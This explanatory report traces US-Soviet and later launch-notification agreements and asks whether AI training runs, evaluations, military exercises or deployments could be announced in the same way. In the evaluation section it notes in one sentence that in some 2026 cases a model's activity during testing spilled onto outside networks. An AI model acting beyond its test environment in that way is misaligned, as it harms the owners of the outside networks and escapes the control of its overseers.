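# Advance notice of missile launches and whether AI tests could be announced the same way

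## Why are missile tests announced, and what would count as an AI test?

A launch notice is a message in which one government tells another in advance that it plans to fire a missile or a space rocket. A 1971 agreement requires the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, to notify each other of some missile launches, and a 1988 agreement extended this requirement to every launch of a long-range strategic missile. Neither agreement limits the number of tests. Some writers on AI policy now propose that developers or governments announce large AI projects before they start. Whether launch notices are a good model for these announcements depends on what the notices are for and which AI activity these writers mean by a test.

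### What a warning crew can tell in the first minutes

A ballistic missile fires its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts until it comes down. The U.S. Department of State's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to the START arms-reduction treaty of 1991, defines it as a weapon-delivery vehicle with "a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path". An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. That is the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union, according to the text of the earlier SALT II treaty in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) can be launched from much closer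 to its target.

Early warning means detecting such missiles soon after they rise, while leaders can still act. Satellites detect the infrared signal of the rocket's exhaust. The United States began serious planning for these satellites in 1957, according to the National Security Archive (2007), which publishes declassified government records. Radars on the ground then track the missile once it climbs above their horizon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes a rule called dual phenomenology, under which a warning to the president draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. Sunlight that causes a false alarm on a satellite should not also cause one on radar. The Soviet Union built the same two kinds of system, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig,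 2002).

These sensors measure where a missile came from, how fast it is moving and in which direction, but not what the people who fired it intend. A test missile with a dummy warhead can look much like an armed one. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Within that time, the United States would have to detect and assess the launch, hold a conference call between the president and military leaders, and send any order to retaliate before the missiles land. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of that time.

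*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) is one of the more detailed public accounts of how the US system sorts launches. It examines a 2011 internal order from US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, though Hayes notes that a newer order may have replaced it. Crews work in three steps, called detection, discrimination and notification. They first pick out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare, then judge from its heading and location whether it threatens the United States or its interests, and finally pass the result to the command centres. At every step, crews must balance catching real events against reporting false ones, and according to the order, the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". Regional commanders, who face short-range missiles with very short flight times, accept more false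 reports in exchange for speed, but the order leaves little room for error in nuclear warning.

The same order has a separate class, "domestic" events, for launches that the crews already know about. It covers pre-planned American or Canadian launches and scheduled foreign launches from American or Canadian test ranges. So crews classify even domestic launches partly by what they were told beforehand. A launch notice from a rival lets them do the same for the rival's launches.

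Analysts disagree about how likely a mistake is. Podvig (2025), in a working paper on Soviet and Russian nuclear forces, calls accidents and false alarms inevitable in a system so large and complex, and finds that accidents did occur. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics of prompt retaliation point to several false American warnings during the Cold War. Others answer that a president can always wait for more information, and that nobody would now read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. That answer is fairly strong for a single missile when tensions are low, but weaker in a crisis, when each side half expects the other to fire. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the danger is growing now that more countries are launching more rockets and the last US-Russian limits on nuclear arms are gone.

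The most commonly cited case is from 25 January 1995, when officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia detected what looked like a four-stage missile rising off Norway. Its altitude and distance resembled those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched ballistic missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). It was a research rocket sent to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the flight a month earlier, but according to Smithsonian Magazine, Russia failed to pass the information on to the radar technicians. The day after the launch, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the rocket had flown away from Russia, but that unnamed defence officials in Moscow still wondered whether somebody was probing their radar.

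Later accounts often call the episode a near miss with nuclear war, which may be too strong; the next day's newspaper report describes jittery officials and a false news-agency story that Russian forces had shot the rocket down. The accounts agree that Norway sent a notice and that it did not prevent the alarm. The letter may have got lost in the Russian bureaucracy, or officials may have registered it without anyone noticing that this rocket would be much bigger than anything launched from the site before, so that the crews expected a routine flight. Four years later Norway launched another research rocket, again after telling Russia. This time the Russian missile forces calmly announced that they had detected it and that it posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. The Russian statement cited the rocket's trajectory, so the two launches do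 not show how much the notice contributed to the calmer response.

### Notices, hotlines, reports and limits

A launch notice is one kind of confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons. It is easily confused with other measures of the same period, partly because the 1971 *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* contains several of them. The full text, available from the U.S. Department of State, covers them in separate articles.

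Articles 2 and 3 cover incident reports, which a government sends after something has gone wrong. Each government must tell the other at once if war could result from an accident or unauthorized act that might set off a nuclear weapon, or from warning systems detecting unidentified objects or signs of interference. Article 6 covers the hotline, the direct link between Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Leaders can use it to send questions, denials or threats, and it is most useful when they are already worried. Article 4 covers advance notice, which a government sends while nothing is wrong, about an event it controls and has scheduled.

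Giving notice of a launch is different from limiting weapons. The SALT talks produced both the 1971 agreement and treaties that restricted missiles and missile defences. According to Alberque and colleagues, the Soviet side wanted restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft in the early discussions, along with safeguards against unauthorized launches and joint action against attacks by third parties. The United States instead proposed notices and reports, including the idea that became Article 4.

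Under that article, each government agrees to notify the other "in advance of any planned missile launches" that "will extend beyond its national territory in the direction of the other Party". The article therefore covers a launch only if the missile will both leave the launching country's territory and head toward the other country.

A Soviet missile fired from the west of the country to Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, would fly thousands of kilometres without leaving Soviet territory, so Article 4 would require no notice. An American missile fired from Florida down the South Atlantic would leave American territory but fly away from the Soviet Union, so it would not require notice either. A missile fired from the Soviet interior over the Arctic toward Canada and the United States would meet both conditions. Other cases are doubtful because the article gives no angle or distance for judging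 "direction". In June 1975 the Soviet Union began four weeks of missile tests into the Pacific, and the official agency Tass told ships to keep clear of a circle 130 nautical miles in radius, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Soviet tests in Pacific*. Those missiles left Soviet territory, but whether they flew in the direction of the United States depends on how one reads the article.

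The Tass warning also had a different purpose from a launch notice. It went out to the whole world so that falling debris would not hit anyone. Article 4 concerns how the other government's warning crews will interpret a launch. Its conditions fit that purpose reasonably well, since crews use location and heading to decide whether a launch is a threat. But the conditions leave out many launches, and the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* presents the 1988 agreement as the first to cover every ICBM and SLBM launch, whatever the missile's path.

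### Four things that "announcing an AI test" could mean

The START annex defines a flight test as "the launch and subsequent flight of a missile", regardless of its purpose. A government with suitable satellites can detect a flight test on its own, but it needs the notice for an explanation of the launch.

AI policy has no settled definition of a test. People who talk about announcing an AI test may mean a training run, an evaluation, a military exercise or a deployment. One model can go through all of these, sometimes with overlap, and a notice about one need not cover the rest. They also differ in how much an outsider can see. If a rival can't see the activity, announcing it would reveal that it is happening, whereas a missile launch notice explains an event the rival could see anyway.

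A training run is the continuous computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. Thousands of chips process data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at a time. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second without a break for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the true figure would be lower. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a duty to report applies.

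Most proposals for advance notice in AI concern these runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first tell their own government about planned frontier runs, and that risk assessments and official approval might be added later. The paper describes such runs as expensive, long and extensively planned, so a company would have a definite plan to announce well before a run starts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require states to report every run above a set threshold to a treaty body before it begins. The draft goes well beyond confidence-building, because it would also ban the largest runs and let the treaty body halt others.

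Size is only a rough guide to danger, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, but grants that much of the danger may come from post-training, when the model is refined, or from inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. It also expects better methods to make dangerous runs possible with less and less computing power. A missile, by contrast, does not stay equally dangerous as its range shrinks.

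From outside, another state might see a data centre's buildings, power supply and cooling equipment, and perhaps learn of large purchases of chips. It would struggle to tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, and could mistake a commercial project for a military one, or for a bid to pull decisively ahead. It would worry about losing a race, whereas radar operators worry about a missile landing within half an hour. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes devices on AI chips that could confirm what the chips have done, argues for confidence-building as a way to ease the worry about losing a race, because a developer or state that can see its peers keeping to shared norms will feel less pressure to break them.

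An evaluation tests what a model can or will do, including whether it can hack into computers, and is the closest match to the ordinary sense of "test". Developers run evaluations on finished models and at intervals during training. Other states normally see nothing, because the work happens on the developer's own machines. If the model's activity spills onto outside networks, as it did in some cases in 2026, the state where those networks are located sees an intrusion and may take it for a deliberate attack by a foreign government.

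In a military exercise involving AI, armed forces rehearse operations with systems that steer drones, pick out targets or advise commanders. Other states can watch the ships, aircraft and troops and pick up some of the radio traffic, but they can hardly see which decisions the software is making. They might mistake the exercise for preparations to attack, an old problem with all military exercises. They might also misjudge how much decision-making humans have handed over to the software.

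Deployment means putting a model to use, whether publicly or privately. A public release is visible to everyone, and a foreign government can try the model itself. When a developer uses a model only among its own staff, or an armed force installs one in its command system, outsiders may see no sign of it for months. A rival could therefore mistake the public release for the developer's best model, or suspect hidden use and prepare against a system that does not exist.

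## How did the 1971 duty grow into the 1988 agreement, and what must a notice say?

Article 4 of the 1971 agreement sets out the launch duty in a single sentence, and American and Soviet negotiators spent the next seventeen years trying to fill in what it left out. One attempt was a by-product of a naval agreement, and another failed along with the SALT II treaty. A third remained in the unfinished draft of START for years, until the two governments took it out and signed it as a separate agreement in May 1988.

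### What Article 4 left out

Article 4 exempts any missile that stays over its own country or flies away from the other one. The first exemption mostly helped the Soviet Union, where crews could fire a missile across several time zones without crossing a border. The continental United States is only about 4,500 kilometres wide, less than the minimum range of an ICBM, so American crews had to test over the ocean.

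The sentence also sets no minimum notice period. It requires notice "in advance", so a message sent ten minutes before liftoff would comply. It doesn't list what a notice must contain either. A government could comply by announcing that a launch was coming, without giving the date, the launch site or the place where the missile would land. A crew would then have little information for matching a radar track to the announcement.

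The choice of channel is almost as open. According to the text published by the U.S. Department of State, Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent matters and lets the two governments send everything else by any means they like, including through diplomats. A notice handed to an embassy would still have to reach the officers watching the radar screens.

Article 4 may have so little detail because routine missile tests were not the main concern of either of the two special working groups the SALT delegations set up. One group worked on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hotline. The drafters did allow for later changes through consultations and amendments under Article 7. Article 4 is also broader in one respect than the 1988 agreement. It covers missile launches of any kind, with no minimum range, while the 1988 agreement covers only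 ICBMs and SLBMs.

### Hazard notices in 1972 and the SALT II article

The two navies produced the first partial remedy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American and Soviet ships had bumped one another and their aircraft had made threatening passes, and in March 1968 the United States proposed talks. Two months later, a Soviet bomber crashed off Norway while flying dangerously low over the aircraft carrier USS Essex. Alberque and colleagues believe the crash came close to setting off a conflict. The Soviet Union accepted the invitation in November 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

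Most of that agreement concerns how ships and aircraft should behave near each other. But Article VI requires a public warning before either country does anything on the high seas that endangers ships or aircraft, including landing a missile in the ocean. The countries issue these warnings as Notices to Airmen and Mariners, three to five days ahead according to Alberque and colleagues. Each notice states which area to avoid and when.

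These hazard notices give a lead time and a location, both missing from Article 4. But they need not identify the hazard, according to the narrative in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*. A notice that closes part of the Pacific for four days could mean a missile test, naval gunnery or a falling rocket stage, and it need not name a launch site. A country also has no duty to issue a notice for a missile that lands on its own soil. An intelligence officer could combine a notice with other clues to make a good guess about the hazard, but a warning crew would want more certainty.

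The SALT II treaty, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna in June 1979, came closer to the 1988 agreement. Article XVI would have required each side to notify the other "well in advance" of each planned ICBM launch, and the missile's direction would no longer have mattered. The only exception was for single launches that were meant to stay within national territory and came from test ranges or from areas where a country based its ICBMs.

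Multiple launches would have required notice even within a country's own territory. An agreed interpretation, which the Federation of American Scientists prints alongside the treaty, defines a multiple launch as one that puts two or more of a country's ICBMs in flight at the same time. The negotiators presumably included this rule because a salvo looks more like the start of an attack than a single missile does.

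SALT II's notice rule, Article XVI, refers only to ICBM launches, both in the Federation's copy and in The American Presidency Project's. "ICBM" is unlikely to be shorthand that includes SLBMs, because other articles name SLBMs separately, including Article III, which limits the launchers of both. The U.S. Department of State is therefore right that the treaty had no notice provision for SLBMs, and Alberque and colleagues are wrong to describe a pledge to notify each ICBM or SLBM launch. The 1971 and 1972 rules would have remained the only ones for submarine launches.

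Article XVI also required notice "well in advance" without specifying how many hours, and left the procedures to the Standing Consultative Commission, a US-Soviet body that handled questions about arms treaties. Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and neither country ratified it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both countries still honoured its terms until 1986, but Alberque and colleagues note that the notification regime never entered into force.

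### From Reagan's proposal to a separate agreement

On 22 November 1982, President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States had sent the Soviet leadership a set of proposals for reducing the risk of nuclear war. They included advance notice of every test launch of an ICBM, an SLBM or a land-based intermediate-range missile, whatever its direction. Talks opened in Geneva two days later. According to Alberque and colleagues, Soviet negotiators refused to consider confidence-building measures separately from a final arms treaty. After a round of talks ended in December 1983, they would not schedule another, because of the dispute over intermediate-range missiles.

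Launch notices therefore had to wait for START. During the negotiations, the two sides drafted similar procedures, which went into the joint draft of the treaty. The rest of the treaty was much harder to settle.

Meanwhile, members of Congress were considering where notices should be sent. In November 1983 a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed "crisis control centres" in Washington and Moscow. The centres would handle the notices due under the 1971 and 1972 agreements and give the two governments a reliable channel in a crisis. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in November 1985 to have experts study the idea, and formal talks followed in 1987. The two foreign ministers signed the resulting agreement on 15 September that year, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, and the centres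 began work on 1 April 1988.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are more modest than the senators' proposal. They mainly exchange the notices and information that arms-control agreements require. They do not manage crises or replace the hotline or ordinary diplomacy. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defense.

A protocol to the 1987 agreement lists the first two kinds of message the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry, which were missile-launch notices under Article 4 of the 1971 agreement and under Article VI of the 1972 agreement. Article 4 notices therefore got a designated channel sixteen years after the two countries signed the 1971 agreement. The protocol also commits the two governments to agree on the scope and format of these messages, and it allows either government to send extra ones as a gesture of goodwill.

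A second protocol describes the equipment. Two satellite circuits connected fax machines of the same make and model, which ran at 4,800 bits per second. A microprocessor scrambled each message by combining it with random data from a floppy disk, and each government delivered the keys through its embassy. Messages from Washington were in English, and those from Moscow were in Russian. The United States provided the equipment, and the Soviet Union paid for its share.

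The agreement's terms were public, but the messages sent under it are confidential unless both governments agree otherwise. Friedersdorf (1988), who represented the United States at the Conference on Disarmament, sent the conference the complete text, including the size of the floppy disks, in *Letter Dated 8 March 1988 Addressed to the President of the Conference*.

About six weeks after the centres opened, the American and Soviet foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, met in Geneva, where the United States proposed taking the launch-notice provisions out of the draft START treaty and signing them at once. According to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the chief American negotiator handed over a draft, and on 29 May the Soviet side accepted the idea and replied with a very similar draft. The negotiators finished the text in time for the ministers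 to sign it at the Moscow summit on 31 May.

It is unclear why the Soviet side dropped its earlier objection to separate measures. The summit probably helped, since this agreement was ready and START was not. Because the agreement was separate, the duty did not depend on START, which the two governments did not sign until 1991. START's own launch provisions lapsed in December 2009, according to Alberque and colleagues, while the 1988 agreement has no end date.

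### The 1988 agreement, article by article

Article I requires each government to notify the other, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and at least 24 hours ahead, of the planned date, launch area and impact area for any launch of an ICBM or SLBM. The notice need not give the hour of launch. The word "any" removes the old conditions about borders and direction and leaves no exception for training flights or reliability checks, which the Reagan Library's statement lists alongside tests as reasons for firing these missiles.

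The table below applies the successive rules to four planned launches and shows which of them would have required a message.

| Planned launch | 1971, Article 4 | 1972 hazard notice | SALT II, Article XVI (never in force) | 1988 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Soviet ICBM from a test range in the west of the country to Kamchatka | No | No | No | Yes |
| Two Soviet ICBMs in flight together on the same route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
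| One American ICBM from California to the Marshall Islands | Probably not, given its direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One American SLBM from waters off Florida down the South Atlantic | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The 1988 agreement does not cover shorter-range missiles, although Reagan's 1982 proposal had included intermediate-range ones. That gap mattered less by 1988, because the two countries had agreed the previous December to destroy their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The agreement also does not mention space rockets or bind any third country. For both reasons, it did not cover the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russian radar officers in 1995.

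Under Article II, a notice remains valid for four days, counting from the launch date it gives. If the launch is postponed within those four days, or is cancelled, the sender need not report the change. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the launch date is the first of the four days or the count starts the day after.

Article III specifies how precisely the sender must describe the two places. If a missile is fired from land, including an SLBM fired from a test pad, the notice gives the launch area. For a launch from a submarine, the notice gives only the sea or bay, or else the quadrant of the ocean, defined as a ninety-degree sector covering about a quarter of the ocean's area. The Pacific covers roughly 165 million square kilometres, so a quadrant of it is about four times the size of the United States. The sender can therefore announce a submarine launch without helping anyone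 find the submarine.

The notice must give the coordinates of the impact area, either as its corner points or as the centre and radius of a circle. If the missile's reentry vehicles, which carry warheads or dummies back through the atmosphere, will come down in several places, the notice must cover them all. But the sender decides how large each area is.

Article IV provides for amendments, and for consultations when both sides want them. Article V leaves duties under other agreements unchanged, so the 1971 and 1972 rules still apply. Under Article VI, the agreement took effect the day it was signed and has no end date, but either government can end it with 12 months' written notice.

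A government leaving the 1988 agreement must give twelve months' notice but need not give a reason, whereas SALT II would have required six months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that threatened the government's supreme interests. The 1988 agreement therefore rules out a quick exit during a dispute, though a government could still break the agreement and stop sending notices.

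### A notice for an invented test

Suppose the United States plans to fire an ICBM on Wednesday 10 March 2027 from Vandenberg, on the California coast, to the Marshall Islands, about 7,800 kilometres away. The notice below has an invented layout, but its entries are those that Articles I and III require.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| From and to | Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, Washington, to the centre in Moscow |
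| Time sent | Monday 8 March 2027, 14:00 UTC |
| Event | Planned launch of an ICBM |
| Planned launch date | Wednesday 10 March 2027 |
| Launch area | Vandenberg, California |
| Impact area | Circle with a radius of 100 kilometres, centred on 9°00′ N, 167°30′ E |

The notice would reach Moscow 34 hours before 10 March begins, well within the deadline. It leaves out the missile model, the number of dummy warheads, the hour of launch and the purpose of the flight. The circle covers about 31,400 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium, and Washington could have drawn it larger.

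If bad weather delays the launch by two days, to Friday 12 March, Washington sends no new notice because the original is still valid. The Russian warning crews should already expect a launch that day.

If a faulty part delays the launch by six days, to Tuesday 16 March, the notice will have expired on the 13th or 14th, depending on how one counts the four days. Washington must send a new notice with the new date at least 24 hours before the launch. If the delay is exactly four days, to Sunday 14 March, the original notice may or may not still apply, so a careful official would send a second one, which takes almost no effort. Bringing the launch forward also requires a new notice, because the four days run only from the date in the original.

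If Washington cancels the test, it again sends nothing, and the notice expires. Until then, Moscow cannot tell whether the launch was cancelled or delayed, so its crews would keep expecting a missile for up to four days. This is inconvenient but poses little danger.

The United States would also have to publish a hazard notice for the ocean around the impact area. With three to five days' lead time, it would appear between 5 and 7 March, before the launch notice to Moscow, so any ship's captain in the region could already know that something dangerous was due there. Moscow would also learn from the launch notice that the hazard was an ICBM coming from California.

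### Why the duty was cheap to keep

Alberque and colleagues know of no reported disruption to the exchange of notices since 1988. The terms of the agreement partly explain this, and the most important is probably that it does not limit testing. A government that wants to fire ten missiles in a year sends ten notices. The two governments did not have to decide how many tests were fair or whose missiles were worse, whereas they had to make similar judgments to set the weapons limits in SALT and START.

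The agreement also works without inspectors. Each country's satellites and radars would detect the other's ICBM launch, so a government that failed to send a notice would probably be caught within minutes. The sensors also offer some protection against a false notice. If Washington announced a flight to the Marshall Islands and the missile headed over the Arctic, Russian crews would see the mismatch from its track. However, radar cannot confirm that a missile flying along the announced path was launched for training.

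Each notice has a fixed set of entries, which limits the paperwork. An official can fill them in from the test plan without asking diplomats to justify the launch or engineers to describe the missile. For a test over the ocean, much of the same information already goes to ships and aircraft. START later required more information, including details of the radio signals that a missile sends during flight.

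The agreement also leaves room for delays and small errors. Weather and technical faults often delay missile tests, and a rule requiring an exact hour would have turned ordinary delays into violations and then into diplomatic complaints. The four-day window covers most short delays. The sender chooses the size of the impact area, which reduces the risk that a missile landing slightly off course will count as a breach.

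Besides launch notices, the standing centres carried the inspection messages required by the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and later those of other agreements. This other work made the centres useful, because staff who use a line regularly will notice when it fails, but might not if it is reserved for a few missile tests a year. Representatives of the two centres must also meet at least once a year to discuss how the system is running.

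Because these terms are easy to meet, a notice contains rather little information. A warning crew learns that a missile may be launched from a known place on one of about four days, and that it should land in an area whose size the launching side chooses. For a submarine launch, the notice may only narrow the launch location to a quarter of an ocean. That is still far more than Article 4 guaranteed, and it's probably enough to keep a single expected missile from looking like a surprise attack.

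The agreement also covers a notice only until it reaches the receiving office. It sets a deadline for the sender but none for passing the notice on to the people who watch the sensors. That step failed in Russia before the Norwegian launch of 1995. The American centre belongs to the State Department, so diplomats have to pass a Russian notice to the military before it can help a warning crew. Each government has to organize that handover itself.

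## Which launch-notice agreements have held, and which have not?

The messages that Washington and Moscow exchange under the 1988 agreement are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them against actual launches and instead judge compliance mainly by whether either government complains about the other. By that measure, the 1988 agreement has the best record of its kind. More ambitious arrangements have done worse, and two that the same governments signed in 2000 never began operating.

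### The 1988 agreement after New START

The absence of complaints is weaker evidence than an inspection record, but it is still some evidence, because the two governments have quarrelled openly over other arms agreements. Washington accused Moscow of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and Moscow has questioned American compliance with New START, the 2010 treaty that capped both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. An unannounced launch would also be easy to spot by satellite. One government may still have noticed a lapse and raised it privately, perhaps at the yearly meeting between the two centres.

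In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. The United States later said that from 1 June it would stop telling Russia about the status and location of the missiles and launchers the treaty covered. According to China Daily, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, responded that Russia would send no more notices under New START but would keep announcing ICBM and SLBM launches under the 1988 agreement. He said the United States intended to do the same, "at least in words".

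New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. That day, a Russian military analyst, Igor Korotchenko, urged both countries to keep exchanging launch notices, in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*. He described the notices as a practice under New START, but the 1988 agreement separately requires them, as the US State Department had noted in its April 2025 compliance report, quoted by Alberque and colleagues.

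A month after the expiry, Ryabkov said the 1988 agreement was working, according to RIA Novosti's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026). He is not a neutral source, and RIA Novosti is a state agency. But in May 2026, Alberque and colleagues also found no accusations from either side since February and concluded that the notices continue.

### The Oreshnik notices

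On 21 November 2024 Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile carrying a non-nuclear warhead, at a defence plant in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024) quotes the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, as saying that Moscow sent Washington an automatic notice 30 minutes before the launch. In Interfax's *U.S. pre-notified by Russia of Oreshnik missile launch*, a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that a warning came "briefly before the launch", but the 30-minute figure comes from the Russian side.

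Thirty minutes is far less than the 24 hours the 1988 agreement requires, so whether Russia broke the agreement depends on whether the Oreshnik is an ICBM. Peskov said it was an intermediate-range missile and that Russia had no duty to announce it, according to TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*. According to Long War Journal (2026), the Pentagon also called it intermediate-range, but added that Russia had based it on an ICBM model, the RS-26 Rubezh. A missile is an ICBM if its range is above 5,500 kilometres, whatever design it is based on. Since both governments put the Oreshnik below that range, the agreement did not cover it and the notice was voluntary. The case shows that a government could avoid the duty by classifying a doubtful missile as intermediate-range.

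Peskov first said that an automatic system had sent the warning because the missile was ballistic. Two days later he called the warning "a responsible move" by Russia, according to TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*. The first explanation weakens the second, because if the system sends a warning for every ballistic missile, this one was not much of a gesture.

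Alberque and colleagues describe launch notices as a way to signal that a launch is a test, but this notice was for an attack. It was useful to American crews because it told them the missile was not coming for them. Thirty minutes may be enough for that if the centre in Washington passes the warning on at once. The notice did not make the missile any less dangerous to people in Dnipro. Ryabkov later called the notice a stabilizing factor and said that Russia was committed to the practice, according to Nukta's *Russia warns US against spiral of escalation*.

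Russia fired an Oreshnik at Ukraine again in January 2026, and it's unclear whether Moscow warned the United States. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a Moscow institute, said he did not know, while other nuclear analysts suggested that Washington had received notice, according to The War Zone's *Russia's Oreshnik Intermediate-Range Ballistic Missile Used In Large-Scale Attack On Ukraine*.

### The joint centre planned in 2000

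In September 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share information from their countries' early-warning systems. Alberque and colleagues trace the idea partly to the Norwegian rocket scare of 1995 and partly to Russia's hope that more openness about missiles would weaken the American case for missile defences. Two agreements followed in 2000.

The first, signed in June, would have set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would have run it day and night, with 62 more Russians in support. They would mostly have exchanged reports of launches that had just happened, drawn from each country's own satellites and radars. A report on a ballistic missile would have given its general class, its heading, and the time and area of its launch and impact. If one country's sensors showed an attack, its officers could have compared this with the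 other country's data.

The centre's coverage was to expand in three phases. The first would cover American and Russian ICBMs and SLBMs. The second would add all detected ballistic missiles that flew more than 1,500 kilometres or rose above 500 kilometres, and the third would lower the minimum range to 500 kilometres. The staff would also have exchanged information about other countries' launches and about falling spacecraft that might confuse a warning system.

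In December 2000 the two foreign ministers, Madeleine Albright and Igor Ivanov, signed a second agreement, a memorandum that covered all space rockets and many ballistic missiles that the 1988 agreement leaves out. A government would have had to announce each launch in advance and also report it afterwards, a second step that the 1988 agreement does not require.

Neither agreement came into operation. Talks on carrying them out stalled in 2001, after George W. Bush became president and prioritised missile defence. The two governments could not agree on who would fund the centre, who would be liable for damage, or how tax would apply. Russia also refused to carry out the memorandum while the United States pursued missile defences with NATO in Europe. Negotiations on the centre resumed under Barack Obama but made little progress, and the governments gave up after Russia violated the treaty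 on intermediate-range missiles.

Maloney (2024), in *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China*, writes that New START carried these two agreements forward. That is hard to reconcile with Alberque and colleagues' account that the two governments were still negotiating over the centre after Obama took office and never opened it.

Much of the trouble had little to do with the content of the notices. The plan required a shared building in a foreign capital, which created problems with funding, liability and tax. The dispute over missile defence was a larger problem, and Russia linked the memorandum to it, much as Soviet negotiators had linked launch notices to a full arms treaty before 1988.

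### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, extends launch notices to many countries. It grew out of an export-control group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members worried about the spread of missiles after a North Korean test in 1998. Russia proposed a rival system with an international monitoring centre and security guarantees for members in good standing. Alberque and colleagues think it probably failed because of its complexity and the quarrel over missile defence.

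The Code is politically binding, so breaking it violates no treaty. Its members can keep and test missiles, but they promise to send one another a yearly declaration of their missile policies and to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets beforehand. According to Maitre (2023), in *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction*, a notice gives the general class of missile or rocket, the launch area, the planned period for the launch and the direction of flight. Austria runs the online platform where the notices appear, so every member can see them at once. The 1988 agreement requires the coordinates of the impact area, which give a warning crew more information than the direction of flight does.

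Members have never agreed on exactly which launches count. Some leave out missiles with a range below 500 kilometres, and Maitre finds that members also differ over sounding rockets, small research rockets that carry instruments to high altitude, like the one Norway launched in 1995.

Ninety-three states joined the Code at the start. Alberque and colleagues give the current number as both 145 and 154, but 145 looks much more likely because Maitre counted 143 in May 2023. India has joined, but China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria have not. China argues that established missile powers wrote the Code, that it neglects developing countries that want to launch satellites, and that the United Nations would be a better place to discuss the subject.

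The two largest missile powers in the Code were slow to follow it. Russia began sending notices in 2004. The United States wanted the agreements of 2000 working first, so their failure also delayed its notices under the Code. Russia stopped in 2008, partly because the United States was not taking part. The Moscow Times reported that in May 2010 the United States told the other 129 members in a confidential note that it would start. It promised notices for commercial and NASA space launches and for "the majority" of ICBM and SLBM launches, but did not explain which ones it excluded.

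One diplomat expected Russia to resume its notices in return, but the Code's notices are confidential too, so it is unknown whether Russia did. Alberque and colleagues say that open sources do not show whether either country has complied since then. They read the lack of complaints about the 1988 agreement as a good sign. A lack of complaints means less for the Code, because both countries have already gone years at a time without giving notices under it.

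Sending notices to more governments does not ensure that they reach the right people inside each one. According to Maitre, the Russian foreign ministry received Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket but failed to forward it to the services that needed it. Radar operators raised an alarm that reached Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, the portable equipment for ordering a nuclear strike, before officers worked out what the rocket was. Maitre recommends that governments route such notices through offices that work at all hours, like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

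### Russia and China

China's missile tests mostly fly north or north-east, toward Russia, and Russian officials disliked getting no warning of them. In 2008 Putin told Bush that his foreign minister was working hard on an agreement with Beijing. Russia and China signed it on 13 October 2009. Maloney calls it China's first bilateral arms-control agreement.

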